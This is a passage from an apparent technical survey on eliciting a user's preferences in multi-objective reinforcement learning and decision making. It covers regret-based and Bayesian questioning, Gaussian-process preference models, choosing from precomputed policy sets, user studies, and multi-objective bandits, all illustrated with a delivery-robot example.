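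Delaying the questions further reduces the number needed. In a preliminary test on random tasks with 50 states, Gilbert and colleagues waited three rounds before asking and needed only about 25 questions, but waiting can make the number of value vectors the program has to keep grow very quickly. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy wait to involve the user until the program has approximated the whole set of undominated value vectors.

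### Using the answers to guide the search

A program can also use worst-case regret to decide which policies to learn. For linear utilities, the largest possible loss is always at a corner of W, which for the robot is an end of the interval. The best available utility is the highest of several straight lines, so it can only bend upwards as w increases. Subtracting the recommended policy's line doesn't change this, and a curve that only bends upwards is highest at one of its ends. So the program only needs to learn the best policy for the weights at each corner.

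Suppose the robot hasn't learned any policies and its user has w = 0.5. Training at w = 0 and w = 1 produces D and A. A has the smaller worst-case loss, 7, and the program asks "A or D?" The user says A, which puts w above 0.4375. Training at 0.4375 produces B, so the program asks "A or B?" The user says B, which leaves w between 0.4375 and 2/3. A fourth training run, at 2/3, finds nothing better than B, so the worst-case loss is zero. The program never learned C, but its guarantee covers C too. The guarantee holds only if training finds the best policy at each corner; otherwise, the worst-case loss will look smaller than it is.

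*A regret-based incremental elicitation for multi-criteria force design* (Mak-Hau, Cao and Yearwood, 2021) describes a similar method that Benabbou, Leroy and Lust published in 2020. The method solves the problem for a population of weights, asks the user to compare the solutions, and combines weights that still fit the answers to create new ones. It measures regret only against the solutions it has found, so its worst-case guarantee is certain to cover all other solutions only if the population includes every corner of W.

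Benabbou and Perny had already combined regret-based questions with a search over paths in *Incremental weight elicitation for multiobjective state space search* (2015), which lets the user's answers rule out partial solutions. Suppose the robot can reach a junction by two routes, the first with time 4 and risk 3, the second with time 6 and risk 1. With a weight of w on time and 1 − w on risk, the weighted totals are 3 + w and 1 + 5w. If the user's answers show that w is above 0.5, the program can discard the second route and every longer route that begins with it, because any path onward from the junction adds the same amount to both totals. Without the answers, it would have to keep both routes and all their continuations.

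### When an answer is wrong

One wrong answer can permanently remove the user's true utility from W. If the user with w = 0.8 mistakenly chooses C over B in the first answer and ends up with C, the program reports a worst-case loss of zero, though the real loss is 2.8.

The program also cannot detect the mistake. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the current-solution strategy only asks questions to which both answers are still possible, so users cannot contradict themselves. This keeps W from becoming empty, but it also hides errors. Redundant questions could reveal some of them. The mistaken answer implies that the user prefers D to A, so if the program asked anyway and the user chose A, the contradiction would reveal an error. Deleting the oldest answer, as Zionts and Wallenius did, would then fix the problem, but only because the oldest answer is the wrong one in this case.

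Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work and suggested constraints that allow for approximate indifference. For example, the program could take "B over C" to mean only that B is at most half a point worse than C, which gives w ≥ 0.3 instead of w ≥ 0.4. This raises the worst-case loss from 1.6 to 2. It protects users who misjudge a close comparison, but it doesn't help the user with w = 0.8, for whom B is two points better than C.

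Mak-Hau and colleagues consider several users who disagree, and treat their opposite answers as a way to finish sooner. If one user prefers B to C and another prefers C to B, the only weight that satisfies both answers is 0.4. The program then calculates a worst-case loss of zero for both B and C. But if the users' true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, their contradictory answers have ruled out both weights, and choosing B gives the first user a loss of 1.4 and the second a loss of 2.

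A more thorough repair is to stop treating answers as certain. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, extended interactive value iteration to an agent that learns from experience and a user who makes mistakes. They assumed that the probability of preferring V to V′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−c(u(V) − u(V′))))

where c measures the user's reliability. With c = 1, the user with w = 0.8 would wrongly choose C over B about 12% of the time. The program fits the unknown rewards to all the answers and refits them to random resamples of those answers to see how much the estimates vary. It asks the user only when this variation leaves the preferred option in doubt. A single wrong answer can then be outweighed by later ones, but the program no longer has a guaranteed limit on the loss.

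In Weng and colleagues' tests on random tasks, the learned values stayed within about 1% of those from an agent that always knew the correct comparison. They gave no error rate for the simulated user, so the tests don't show how many mistakes the method can handle. The user also had to make roughly 8% to 20% of the comparisons. Each run had 100,000 learning steps with at least one comparison per step, so the user faced at least 8,000 questions, far more than any real user would answer.

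## Modelling the user's utility as a probability distribution

A Bayesian program starts with a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions, called the prior, and updates it after each answer. The prior can include information about earlier users. Later answers can outweigh a wrong one, but the method lacks the guarantee that minimax regret provides. The updated distribution, called the posterior, also lets the program estimate how much another question would help.

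The revision follows Bayes' rule. For a linear utility with a weight of w on speed, it is

p(w | answer) = p(answer | w) × p(w) / p(answer)

The response model supplies p(answer | w), the probability that a user with weight w gives that answer. Dividing by the overall probability of the answer makes the posterior add up to 1.

### One answer from the robot's user

Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, and users answer correctly 80% of the time, however easy the question. The delivery robot's user says they prefer B to C, which is the right answer if w is above 0.4. The probability of that was 0.60, and it is now

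(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.857

| Policy | Probability of being best, before | After "B over C" | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 0.333 | 0.476 | 7.03 |
| B (8, 6) | 0.267 | 0.381 | 7.26 |
| C (5, 8) | 0.200 | 0.071 | 6.11 |
| D (1, 9) | 0.200 | 0.071 | 3.97 |

The program recommends B, the policy with the highest expected utility, even though A is more likely to be the best. B's utility is never much lower than A's, while A is a very bad choice if w is low. With a linear utility, the program needs only the average of w, now 0.63, to find the policy with the highest expected utility. The minimax-regret program switched to A after the same answer because it ruled out every w below 0.4.

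The user with w = 0.8 who said C by mistake had a loss of 2.8 under minimax regret. The Bayesian program also recommends C at first. But if it then asks "A or B?" and the user correctly says A, the average of w rises to 0.49, the recommendation changes to B and the loss falls to 0.8.

### Learning the prior from earlier users

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used a prior of this kind to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. Both available tests can cause a miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians had often applied one utility function to everybody, and so recommended testing to all women over 35.

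The researchers fitted the prior to four fifths of the utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 women, and tested the program on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. The program asked about gambles, such as whether the user would accept a treatment that cures a condition with some probability and otherwise kills. It chose the question with the highest value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the final decision, and stopped when the expected utility loss fell below a threshold.

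The model had 108 possible outcomes to value, but with the looser of two thresholds the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04, but the worst was 0.28. The tighter threshold required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the worst loss to 0.087. Boutilier and colleagues' objection to relying on averages applies to the woman who lost 0.28. The early questions were easy to answer. The first asked about a probability that was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference.

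This program still treated each answer as certain. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) allowed for wrong answers and added a penalty for each question. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the program cannot observe the true state and has to infer it from noisy signals. Here, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The program can either ask a question, incur the penalty and observe an answer, or make a final decision and receive the user's utility for it. The best plan also determines when to stop asking.

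### Linear utility with logistic answers

The 80% model is crude, because people make fewer mistakes when one option is much better than the other. The logistic response model gives each option a weight of exp(c × utility) and assumes that the user picks options in proportion to these weights:

P(V over V′) = exp(c·u(V)) / (exp(c·u(V)) + exp(c·u(V′)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(c·u(V)) gives the formula that Weng and colleagues used for their unreliable user, in which only the difference in utility matters. The user chooses at random if the utilities are equal, makes a mistake 27% of the time if they differ by 1/c, and makes one less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5/c. For a linear utility, the difference is w·(V − V′), so the posterior after several answers is proportional to

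p(w) × ∏ₖ 1 / (1 + exp(−c w·(Pₖ − Rₖ)))

where Pₖ is the value vector the user preferred in answer k and Rₖ the one they rejected. With many objectives there is no simple formula for the averages, so a program typically draws thousands of possible weights and counts each one in proportion to this product.

For B and C, the difference in utility is 5w − 2. With c = 1 and the same uniform prior, the answer "B over C" raises the probability that w exceeds 0.4 to 0.81, a little less than before. The probabilities of A, B, C and D being best become 0.51, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.06. C and D were equally likely under the 80% model, but here C is about twice as likely as D, because a user who slightly prefers C could easily answer B, while a user who wants D rarely would.

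### Gaussian processes with probit answers

A linear model can never recommend policy E (6.5, 6.9), however many questions the user answers. A Gaussian process avoids this by not assuming any particular formula for the utility. It treats the utilities of all the policies as unknown numbers with a joint normal distribution, in which policies with similar value vectors probably have similar utilities. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to learn such a distribution from comparisons. A simple choice for the covariance between two utilities is

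K(V, V′) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between V and V′)

where κ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With κ = 0.05, the correlation is 0.93 between B and E, 0.72 between B and C, and only 0.04 between A and D.

Chu and Ghahramani's response model assumes that the user perceives each utility with a random error. If the errors are independent and normal, each with standard deviation σ, the user chooses V when u(V) plus its error exceeds u(V′) plus its own. The difference between the two errors has variance 2σ², so

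P(V over V′) = Φ((u(V) − u(V′)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is the probit response model. Its curve is very similar to the logistic one, and the choice between them is mostly a matter of mathematical convenience.

Multiplying a normal prior by these probabilities doesn't give another normal distribution, so the program has to approximate the posterior. It first finds the most probable utilities, by minimising

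S(f) = ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f − Σₖ ln P(answer k)

where f is the list of utilities and Σ in the first term is the matrix of their covariances. That term is large when the utilities are implausible under the prior, for example when two nearly identical policies have very different values. The second is large when the utilities make the user's answers unlikely. Chu and Ghahramani proved that this function is convex, so a standard search can't get stuck in a false minimum. The Laplace approximation then measures how sharply the posterior curves at its peak, and replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature.

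With σ = 0.5, the single answer "B over C" gives estimated utilities of 0.27 for A, 0.19 for B, 0.01 for E, −0.19 for C and −0.29 for D. Only the differences between these values matter. A has the highest estimate, although the user has said nothing about it, because it lies beyond B on the side away from C. Its standard deviation is still 0.95, so its ranking is little more than a guess. The approximation also slightly underestimates the difference between B and C, giving 0.38 instead of the exact mean of 0.43, because the true posterior is skewed.

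The program can set κ and σ to the values that make the user's answers most probable, although a handful of answers provides little information about either. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of different policies compared, but this isn't a problem in a conversation with one user. A Gaussian process also doesn't assume that higher scores are better, so Zintgraf and colleagues add this assumption separately.

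### Choosing the next question

Zintgraf and colleagues' program takes the winner of the last comparison and looks for a policy that might beat it. It picks the one with the highest expected improvement:

EI(V) = E[max(0, u(V) − u*)]

where u* is the estimated utility of the best policy so far. A policy can score well because its estimate is high or because its estimate is very uncertain. After "B over C", the expected improvement over B is 0.42 for A, 0.31 for E, 0.23 for C and 0.18 for D, so the next question is "A or B?" The figure for E is misleading, because the formula treats B's utility as known. E and B are so similar that if E is better than expected, B probably is too, and allowing for this reduces E's expected improvement to about 0.06.

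Chu and Ghahramani suggested asking the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the entropy, or overall uncertainty, of the posterior. The weakness of this criterion is that it also counts reductions in uncertainty that don't affect the decision. Expected value of information instead measures how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. To calculate it, the program works out the expected utility of the policy it would recommend after each possible answer, averages these over the answers, and subtracts the expected utility of its current recommendation.

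For "B or C?", using the 80% model and the uniform prior, the user says B with probability 0.56, which leads to a recommendation of B worth 7.257. Otherwise the program recommends C, worth 6.991. B is worth 7 without any question, so the value of information is

0.56 × 7.257 + 0.44 × 6.991 − 7 = 0.14

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Expected utility if the user simply keeps their pick |
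|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 0.268 | 0.140 | 7.14 |
| A or D? | 0.274 | 0.138 | 6.72 |
| B or D? | 0.236 | 0.125 | 6.87 |
| A or C? | 0.276 | 0.108 | 7.08 |
| C or D? | 0.182 | 0.080 | 6.26 |
| A or B? | 0.249 | 0.033 | 7.00 |

The question "A or B?" is informative, but asking it alone barely improves the program's choice. If the user says A, then A and B have the same expected utility, so the program might as well stay with B. If the user says B, switching to C gains only 0.06.

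The last column treats the same pairs as recommendations, where the user chooses one of the two, possibly by mistake, and the conversation ends. "B or C?" is also the best pair by this measure. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows that if users always answer correctly, the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best set to ask about. With a constant error rate, the same holds for the best set of at most that size.

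To see why, take "A or D?", which is a good question but a bad recommendation. The program would recommend B if the user answered A, and C if the user answered D. Replacing each option with the policy the program would then recommend gives the pair B and C. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the new set's value as a recommendation is always at least the original set's value as a question. Here the two values are 7.14 and 7.138. A set's value as a question is also never lower than its value as a recommendation, because the program can always recommend whatever the user picked. Therefore, no question can beat the best set to recommend.

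The result saves a lot of computation, since the program no longer has to work out a new recommendation for every answer to every possible question. It can also start with any set and repeat the replacement until nothing changes. This shortcut may stop at a set that isn't the best, but it is fast. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports a test with 506 options in which computing the value of information exactly took two weeks and the shortcut took 0.05 seconds.

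With logistic answers, the link is only approximate. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves that, for pairs, the best recommendation is worth at most 0.279/c less than the best question. For the robot with c = 1, the best pair to recommend is A and C, worth 7.49, and the best question is "A or D?", worth 7.50, so the gap is 0.01, far below the limit of 0.28.

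All of these calculations consider only one question ahead. Boutilier gives an example in which this approach fails. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones and dislikes the other four. For each neighbouring pair, one decision is a gamble that leads to either outcome with equal probability. A seventh, safe decision is worth about 0.75. No single answer can raise the expected value of any gamble above that of the safe decision, so every question is assigned zero value and the program asks nothing. Yet three correct answers always identify the pair the user loves. The gamble on that pair is worth about 0.95, and each question reduces utility by only 0.02.

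Planning several questions ahead fixes this in principle. Boutilier's program did most of its computation in advance, taking over three hours for a problem with four outcomes, and could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. However, its approximations were so loose that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. He called the results preliminary.

### Learning the outcomes and the preferences together

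Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose which experiment to run next when only a few can be run. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the model is fitted to a person's comparisons instead of numerical scores. With several objectives, the program can use one model to predict each design's outcomes and another to predict the user's utility for those outcomes. Lin, Obeng and Bakshy (2020), in *Preference Learning for Real-World Multi-Objective Decision Making*, used two such models for a recommender system at Instagram. They fitted the first to past experiments to predict how the settings affected five measures of success, and the second to an engineer's comparisons to predict which results the engineer preferred. Their program could then sample from the two models to propose outcomes that were achievable and probably good. They note that refitting the utility model after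 each round of answers would make this a full interactive search, but they didn't test this.

They did test whether the utility model fitted a real person. When the engineer compared randomly chosen past results, a linear utility and a Gaussian process each predicted 90% of the answers. The engineer complained that many of the options were so bad that nobody would have to choose between them. On 119 comparisons between results that the program predicted to be near the best, the linear model's accuracy fell to 82% and the Gaussian process's to 87%. The gap between the two models amounts to about six answers from one person, so it is weak evidence against linear utilities.

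The other finding matters more for choosing among learned policies, which should all be near the Pareto front. Models trained on the random comparisons did only slightly better than chance on the near-optimal ones, while models trained on the near-optimal comparisons did much better on the random ones. A model trained and tested on easy, unrealistic comparisons may therefore appear accurate but still fail to predict which learned policy the user would choose.

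### When the prior or the response model is wrong

Suppose a question tests whether the weight w is above 0.4. If the program assumes that the user is right 80% of the time, each answer multiplies or divides the odds that w is above 0.4 by 4. If the user is right only 60% of the time, the factor should be 1.5. If the uniform prior is correct and three such answers, with independent errors, all point to a w above 0.4, the program will assign this a probability of 99% when it should assign about 83%, and it will probably stop asking too early. Assuming too much error is safer, but wastes the user's time.

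The response model also affects which question looks best. With perfect answers, the most valuable first question for the robot is "A or C?" With 80% accuracy it is "B or C?", and with logistic answers and c = 1 it is "A or D?" Under the logistic model, the user is right 91% of the time about A and D but only 76% of the time about B and C, so the program selects the starker contrast. This is sensible if people find stark contrasts easier to judge. If they don't, the program will overestimate the value of "A or D?" by a factor of more than three. The value of c also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score while leaving c at 1 would make the modelled user more accurate.

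A bad prior does most harm when there are few answers. Suppose the robot's earlier customers were mostly hospitals, and the prior gives only a 10% chance that w is above 0.4. When a new user with w = 0.8 says they prefer B to C, the program raises that chance only to 31%. A second answer like it raises the chance to 64%. But if the prior had ruled out any w above 0.4, no number of answers would change that. Chajewska and colleagues recognised that preferences depend on circumstances. For example, women who know a child with Down's syndrome tend to rate that outcome differently. But with only 51 utility functions, they had to use the same data for mothers of every age.

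A single utility function may not explain all of a user's answers. A user who would like E best can give answers that no w explains, and a linear model will treat them as mistakes and select some other policy. A Gaussian process can fit this user, but it still assumes that they rank everything on a single scale. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the method to people who cannot tell similar options apart and to people with several conflicting utilities. These models describe some users more accurately, but they have more unknowns to estimate from the same few answers.

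## Learning a set of policies first and asking afterwards

In a-posteriori selection, the system first trains a set of candidate policies that covers the trade-offs users might want (the learning phase). Only then does it question one user about those policies (the selection phase) and run the one they choose (the execution phase). Zintgraf and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly focused on learning and neglected selection, although a poor choice from a perfect set still leaves the user with a policy they don't want.

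*Multi-Objective Decision Making with Guarantees*, a project description from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives the example of traffic lights in a city of about a million people. No control policy minimises both waiting times and pollution, and how to weigh one against the other is a political decision. Engineers can simulate many policies first and then show the politicians what each one would do.

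With this approach, users only compare options they could have. Zintgraf and colleagues restrict their questions to the candidate set because unattainable options could bias the user, raise unrealistic expectations and waste questions. Asking after learning may also make the answers more reliable. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences when they choose, and that these preferences depend on the context.

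One set of policies can also serve many users, or a single user who changes their mind. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a recommender system at Pinterest that needs to learn only once to predict two objectives. Staff can then change the weight between them without retraining. They try a range of weights, discard the dominated results and pick a few policies for live tests. If they dislike the outcome, they can easily switch back. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) proposes that the agent respond to shifts in the user's preferences in small steps, by moving to the next policy along the Pareto front or to a mixture of policies. This may seem steadier to the user than a sudden jump, but large changes take longer.

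### Choosing by eye

The robot's user has only four policies to look at, but real sets are often much larger. Osika and colleagues say that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions. A parallel-coordinates plot gives each objective its own vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across all of them, so with hundreds of policies the lines are hard to tell apart. A scatter plot for every pair of objectives would mean 10 plots for five objectives and 55 for eleven, and the user would have to find the same policy in each one. Software can highlight the best policy on each objective, but for the robot this would highlight A and D but not B or C.

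Osika and colleagues report that Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once, which adds to the difficulty of drawing them.

Visual tools can still help people who know their subject. *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) presents PAVED, a tool that lets users form their preferences as they discover what performance is achievable. Experts confirmed that it was useful for decisions in their daily work, and Cibulski recorded adoptions after four years. But users of such tools usually have to search on their own. *From Information to Choice* (Oral et al., 2023) surveys 88 visual decision tools and finds a notable lack of tools that take account of users' preferences or help elicit them.

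### Letting the program search the set

Zintgraf and colleagues' program searches the candidate set on the user's behalf, using a Gaussian process and expected improvement to pick each policy to ask about. It also adds information to make the model favour higher scores.

The program starts with a linear prior mean, which estimates utility as the average of the objectives before the user has answered any queries. For the robot, this gives 7 for B, 6.7 for E, 6.5 for C, 6 for A and 5 for D, so the program starts with B and E instead of two random policies. This rough guess becomes harmful if the program relies on it for too long. For example, a user who cares almost entirely about safety wants D, which the guess puts last. The program therefore replaces the linear mean with a mean of zero after five queries, so that the estimates depend on the answers.

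The other is a set of virtual comparisons, which the user never sees. The ideal point combines the best score on every objective, and the nadir point combines the worst. For the robot, these are (10, 9) and (1, 2). No policy achieves the ideal point, but any user with a monotonic utility would prefer it to B, and B to the nadir point. Whenever the program selects a policy, it adds the same two comparisons for that policy to its data. Unlike the guess about weights, these comparisons are true for every such user.

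Each round introduces one new policy, and Zintgraf and colleagues compare four ways of asking about it:

- In a pairwise query, the user compares the new policy with the winner of the previous round.
- In a ranking query, the user inserts it into a ranked list of all the policies so far.
- In a clustering query, the user picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.
- In a top-rank query, the user ranks the best few and leaves the rest in one group.

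Suppose a user with w = 0.5 sees B first, followed by E, C, A and D. B wins all four pairwise comparisons, so they don't show how the user ranks the others. A ranking also provides four comparisons (B over E, E over C, C over A and A over D), but these put all five policies in order. If the user clusters E and C as good and A and D as bad, the program gets six comparisons, but none shows which of E and C is better.

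### Simulated users and real ones

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested the program on simulated users with five objectives, averaging the results over 100 runs. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of randomly chosen curves, one per objective, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The users' judgements had random errors with a standard deviation of either 0.01 or 0.1.

Adding information about monotonicity always helped at first. The linear mean gave the program a fast start, but keeping it throughout eventually produced worse results than starting with no prior information. The best combination was a linear mean at the start and virtual comparisons throughout.

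Pairwise queries did worst, finding good policies more slowly and ending with a lower utility, especially when the errors were large. Ranking generally did best, though with large errors it wasn't significantly better than clustering or top-rank. Zintgraf and colleagues believe that a better estimate of the whole utility function helps the program choose what to show next. The simulation may also have favoured lists, because the simulated user gave the program a new judgement of every policy on the list in each round, with new random errors. A real person who has already sorted a list will probably leave most of it unchanged.

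The advantage disappeared when 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tried the program. They chose among 50 random job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. They followed a description of a fictional person rather than their own preferences, so the researchers knew the true utility of each offer. The study left out top-rank queries and the linear mean.

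In one minute per query type, the workers answered an average of about 15 pairwise queries, but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries. All three types led to similar utility, but the workers most often named ranking as the type they would want in a decision tool and liked clustering least. They were slightly more likely to say that ranking took too much effort, and most often felt that the program understood them when it used pairwise queries. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that people like ranking because it gives them more control and lets them see earlier options. This fits Buchanan and Daellenbach's experiment, in which users did best with a method that showed them six outcomes at once.

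Similar evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's comparisons of an agent's behaviour provide the reward for training it. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a test of two tools with ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work. In 21 minutes with each tool, they gave 86.7% more preferences with the one that let them compare groups of behaviours than with the one that showed pairs. The sample was too small to claim statistical significance, and the crowd workers' results suggest that extra comparisons don't always lead to a better choice.

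Zintgraf and colleagues also tried their program on a real problem with the city of Amsterdam. They used traffic software to simulate 256 settings for one of the city's busiest areas, with ten runs of two rush hours for each. The 11 objectives measured delays and queue lengths in different directions and for different types of traffic. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the municipality searched these with both pairwise and ranking queries, stopping when they were satisfied.

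| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query type used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking queries | 8 | 12 |
| Time with pairwise queries | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Time with ranking queries | 1:43 | 6:14 |

The software needed 2,560 runs, but neither expert spent more than nine minutes answering questions. Both found the program useful and preferred ranking. Each was slower with the type of question they used first, so the times don't show which type is faster to answer.

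Both experts chose the same setting with ranking but different ones with pairwise queries, so at least one of them chose differently with the two methods. Nobody can say which choice was better, because the experts' true utilities are unknown. Their agreement with ranking is encouraging, but the program may have contributed to it, since each expert ranked only about a dozen settings or fewer and the linear mean would have steered both towards similar ones at the start.

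### A short menu at the end

The program may still be unsure of the user's preferences when the questions end. Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, let it offer a short menu instead of a single recommendation. The best menu of k policies is the one that maximises the expected utility of the user's favourite on it:

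E[max(u(V₁), …, u(Vₖ))]

For the robot's first four policies, suppose that every w is equally likely and that the user always picks their favourite from the menu.

| Menu size | Best menu | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 7.00 |
| 2 | A, C | 7.64 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 7.78 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 7.83 |

B is the best single recommendation, but the best pair is A and C, which together suit a wider range of users. Checking every possible menu takes too long for a large set, so Huber and colleagues add one option at a time. For the robot, this gives B, then D, then A. The menu of B and D is worth 7.45, a little less than A and C, but the menu of all three is the best possible menu of that size. A general result guarantees that this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best menu's value.

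The program chooses its questions by the same formula, with k = 2, so it always asks about the two options it would offer if it had to stop then. This uses the link between questions and recommendations that Viappiani and Boutilier studied.

Huber and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on four design problems, one with three objectives, one with six and two with nine. The user first compared 12 to 30 random pairs, depending on the problem, and then answered 50 questions chosen by the program. In the a-posteriori version, an evolutionary algorithm approximated the Pareto front beforehand. It used 200 candidates and 500 generations for the problem with three objectives, and 1,500 candidates and 2,500 generations for the others. The interactive version had no precomputed front, and its questions could include any possible design.

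With three objectives, the a-posteriori version did better because its set approximated the front well. With more objectives, it often improved quickly and then stalled because the set was too coarse, while the interactive version kept finding better designs. In a separate test, the simulated user got about 15% or 30% of comparisons between designs in the top 1% wrong, which slowed progress but didn't prevent it. Among menus of 1, 4 and 16 designs, larger menus helped most when the user had answered few questions or made mistakes, but each increase in size brought a smaller benefit.

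These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the interactive version evaluates many new designs to choose each question, and there each design would be a policy that has to be trained. Answering 62 to 80 questions is also a lot for a real person, and the random pairs at the start resemble the unrealistic comparisons that annoyed the engineer at Instagram.

### Behaviour that the scores don't show

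Two policies can have almost the same value vector but behave very differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated submarine that must balance the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Some treasures are on the left of the map and others on the right, so policies with similar scores may go in opposite directions. If the designers didn't know that the waters on the left were hostile, the user couldn't learn of the danger from the scores.

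Mone and colleagues look for such cases automatically. Their program records 50 runs of each policy and uses a neural network to turn each run into a point, so that runs with similar behaviour lie close together. It averages the points for each policy and flags pairs of policies that have similar scores but are far apart in behaviour. In one flagged pair, from 160 policies for a hopping robot, one policy lunged forward with abrupt movements, while the other stayed upright and moved more smoothly. In the pair they examined from 80 policies for a running robot, the differences were hard to see.

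A program can also group policies by both scores and behaviour. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) applies this to 12 policies for driving on a motorway. Three were fast and had similar scores, but one of them kept much further from the car in front. In most of the groupings Osika and colleagues tried, groups based on scores matched groups based on behaviour little better than chance. They suggest showing non-technical users one representative policy from each group. This shortens the list, but a user who never looks inside a group could miss the policy they would like best.

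In both studies, the researchers examined the videos themselves, so the results don't show whether users would make better choices. They do show a problem with the small policy adjustments that *Adaptive Alignment* proposes. The next policy along the front may have nearly the same scores but look completely different to the user.

### Policies missing from the set

A user can't choose a policy that the system never learned. If the robot's set contains only A, C and D, a user with w = 0.5 will end up with C, even though they would prefer B. Their answers won't show that a policy is missing, and the calculated worst-case regret could still be zero.

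Some policies are missing from the set because of how the system learns. Staff at Pinterest generate policies by varying a linear weight, and no weight produces a policy like the robot's E. Zintgraf and colleagues fill such gaps by mixing policies, which only helps users who care about averages.

Other policies are missing because there wasn't time to find them. Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, point out that when designs are expensive to evaluate, the user's favourite is unlikely to be among the few the program finds, even if all of those are Pareto-optimal. They therefore ask the user once, shortly before the search ends. The program predicts the whole Pareto front from the designs it has evaluated, the user picks a point on it, and the program tries once more to find a design the user likes better. This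 can add a design that the original set lacked, but because the front is only a prediction, the point the user picks may be unattainable.

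## Asking while learning in multi-objective bandits

Learning first and asking afterwards assumes that the outcomes of actions taken during learning don't matter. This makes sense in a simulator, but sometimes every action already affects the user. In a 2018 workshop paper, *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues give the example of an ambulance service that has to send out ambulances while still learning how each deployment strategy affects response times, fuel costs and the drivers' stress.

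Suppose the delivery robot has to learn about its four policies on real streets. If it runs each one 100 times before asking anything, a user with w = 0.5 loses 0.875 per delivery on average, for a cumulative regret of 350. If it runs each policy ten times and the user's answers then lead it to B, the regret is only 35. But early questions rely on rough estimates. With the standard deviation of 5 used earlier, an average over ten runs has a standard error of 1.6, so the robot could easily show the user that B is slower than it really is.

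### The multi-objective bandit

The simplest setting for this problem is the multi-armed bandit. An agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward, and its choice does not affect the rewards the arms give later. In a multi-objective bandit, the reward is a vector, and each arm a has an unknown probability distribution over reward vectors, with mean μₐ. For the robot, each of its four policies is an arm, and each delivery is one pull.

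The agent's cumulative regret over T pulls is

E[ Σₜ (u(μ*) − u(μₐ₍ₜ₎)) ]

where a(t) is the arm pulled at time t and μ* is the mean vector of the arm the user would like best. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent never stops making costly choices. If it grows more slowly than that (sub-linearly), the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero.

*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) proves that if at least two conflicting arms are Pareto-optimal, an agent that ignores users' preferences has linear regret for some users. For example, the agent in *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Yahyaa and Manderick) is meant to find all the Pareto-optimal arms and play them evenly. For the robot's user with w = 0.5, that would mean losing 0.875 per delivery forever.

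### Thompson sampling

Even with a single objective, a bandit agent has to balance using the arm that looks best against trying others that might be better. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does this by keeping a posterior for each arm's mean reward. At each step, it samples a mean for each arm from its posterior, pulls the arm with the highest sample and updates that arm's posterior with the observed reward.

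Suppose the robot cares only about being on time. Route X was on time on 6 of 10 trips and route Y on 1 of 2. If the robot initially treats every on-time rate as equally likely, the rate it draws for Y will be higher than the rate it draws for X 38% of the time, so it will take Y that often. If Y is then on time on only two of its next eight trips, the chance of taking Y falls to 10%. The robot therefore tries Y often while it knows little about the route, and rarely once the evidence is against it.

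### Drawing the weights as well

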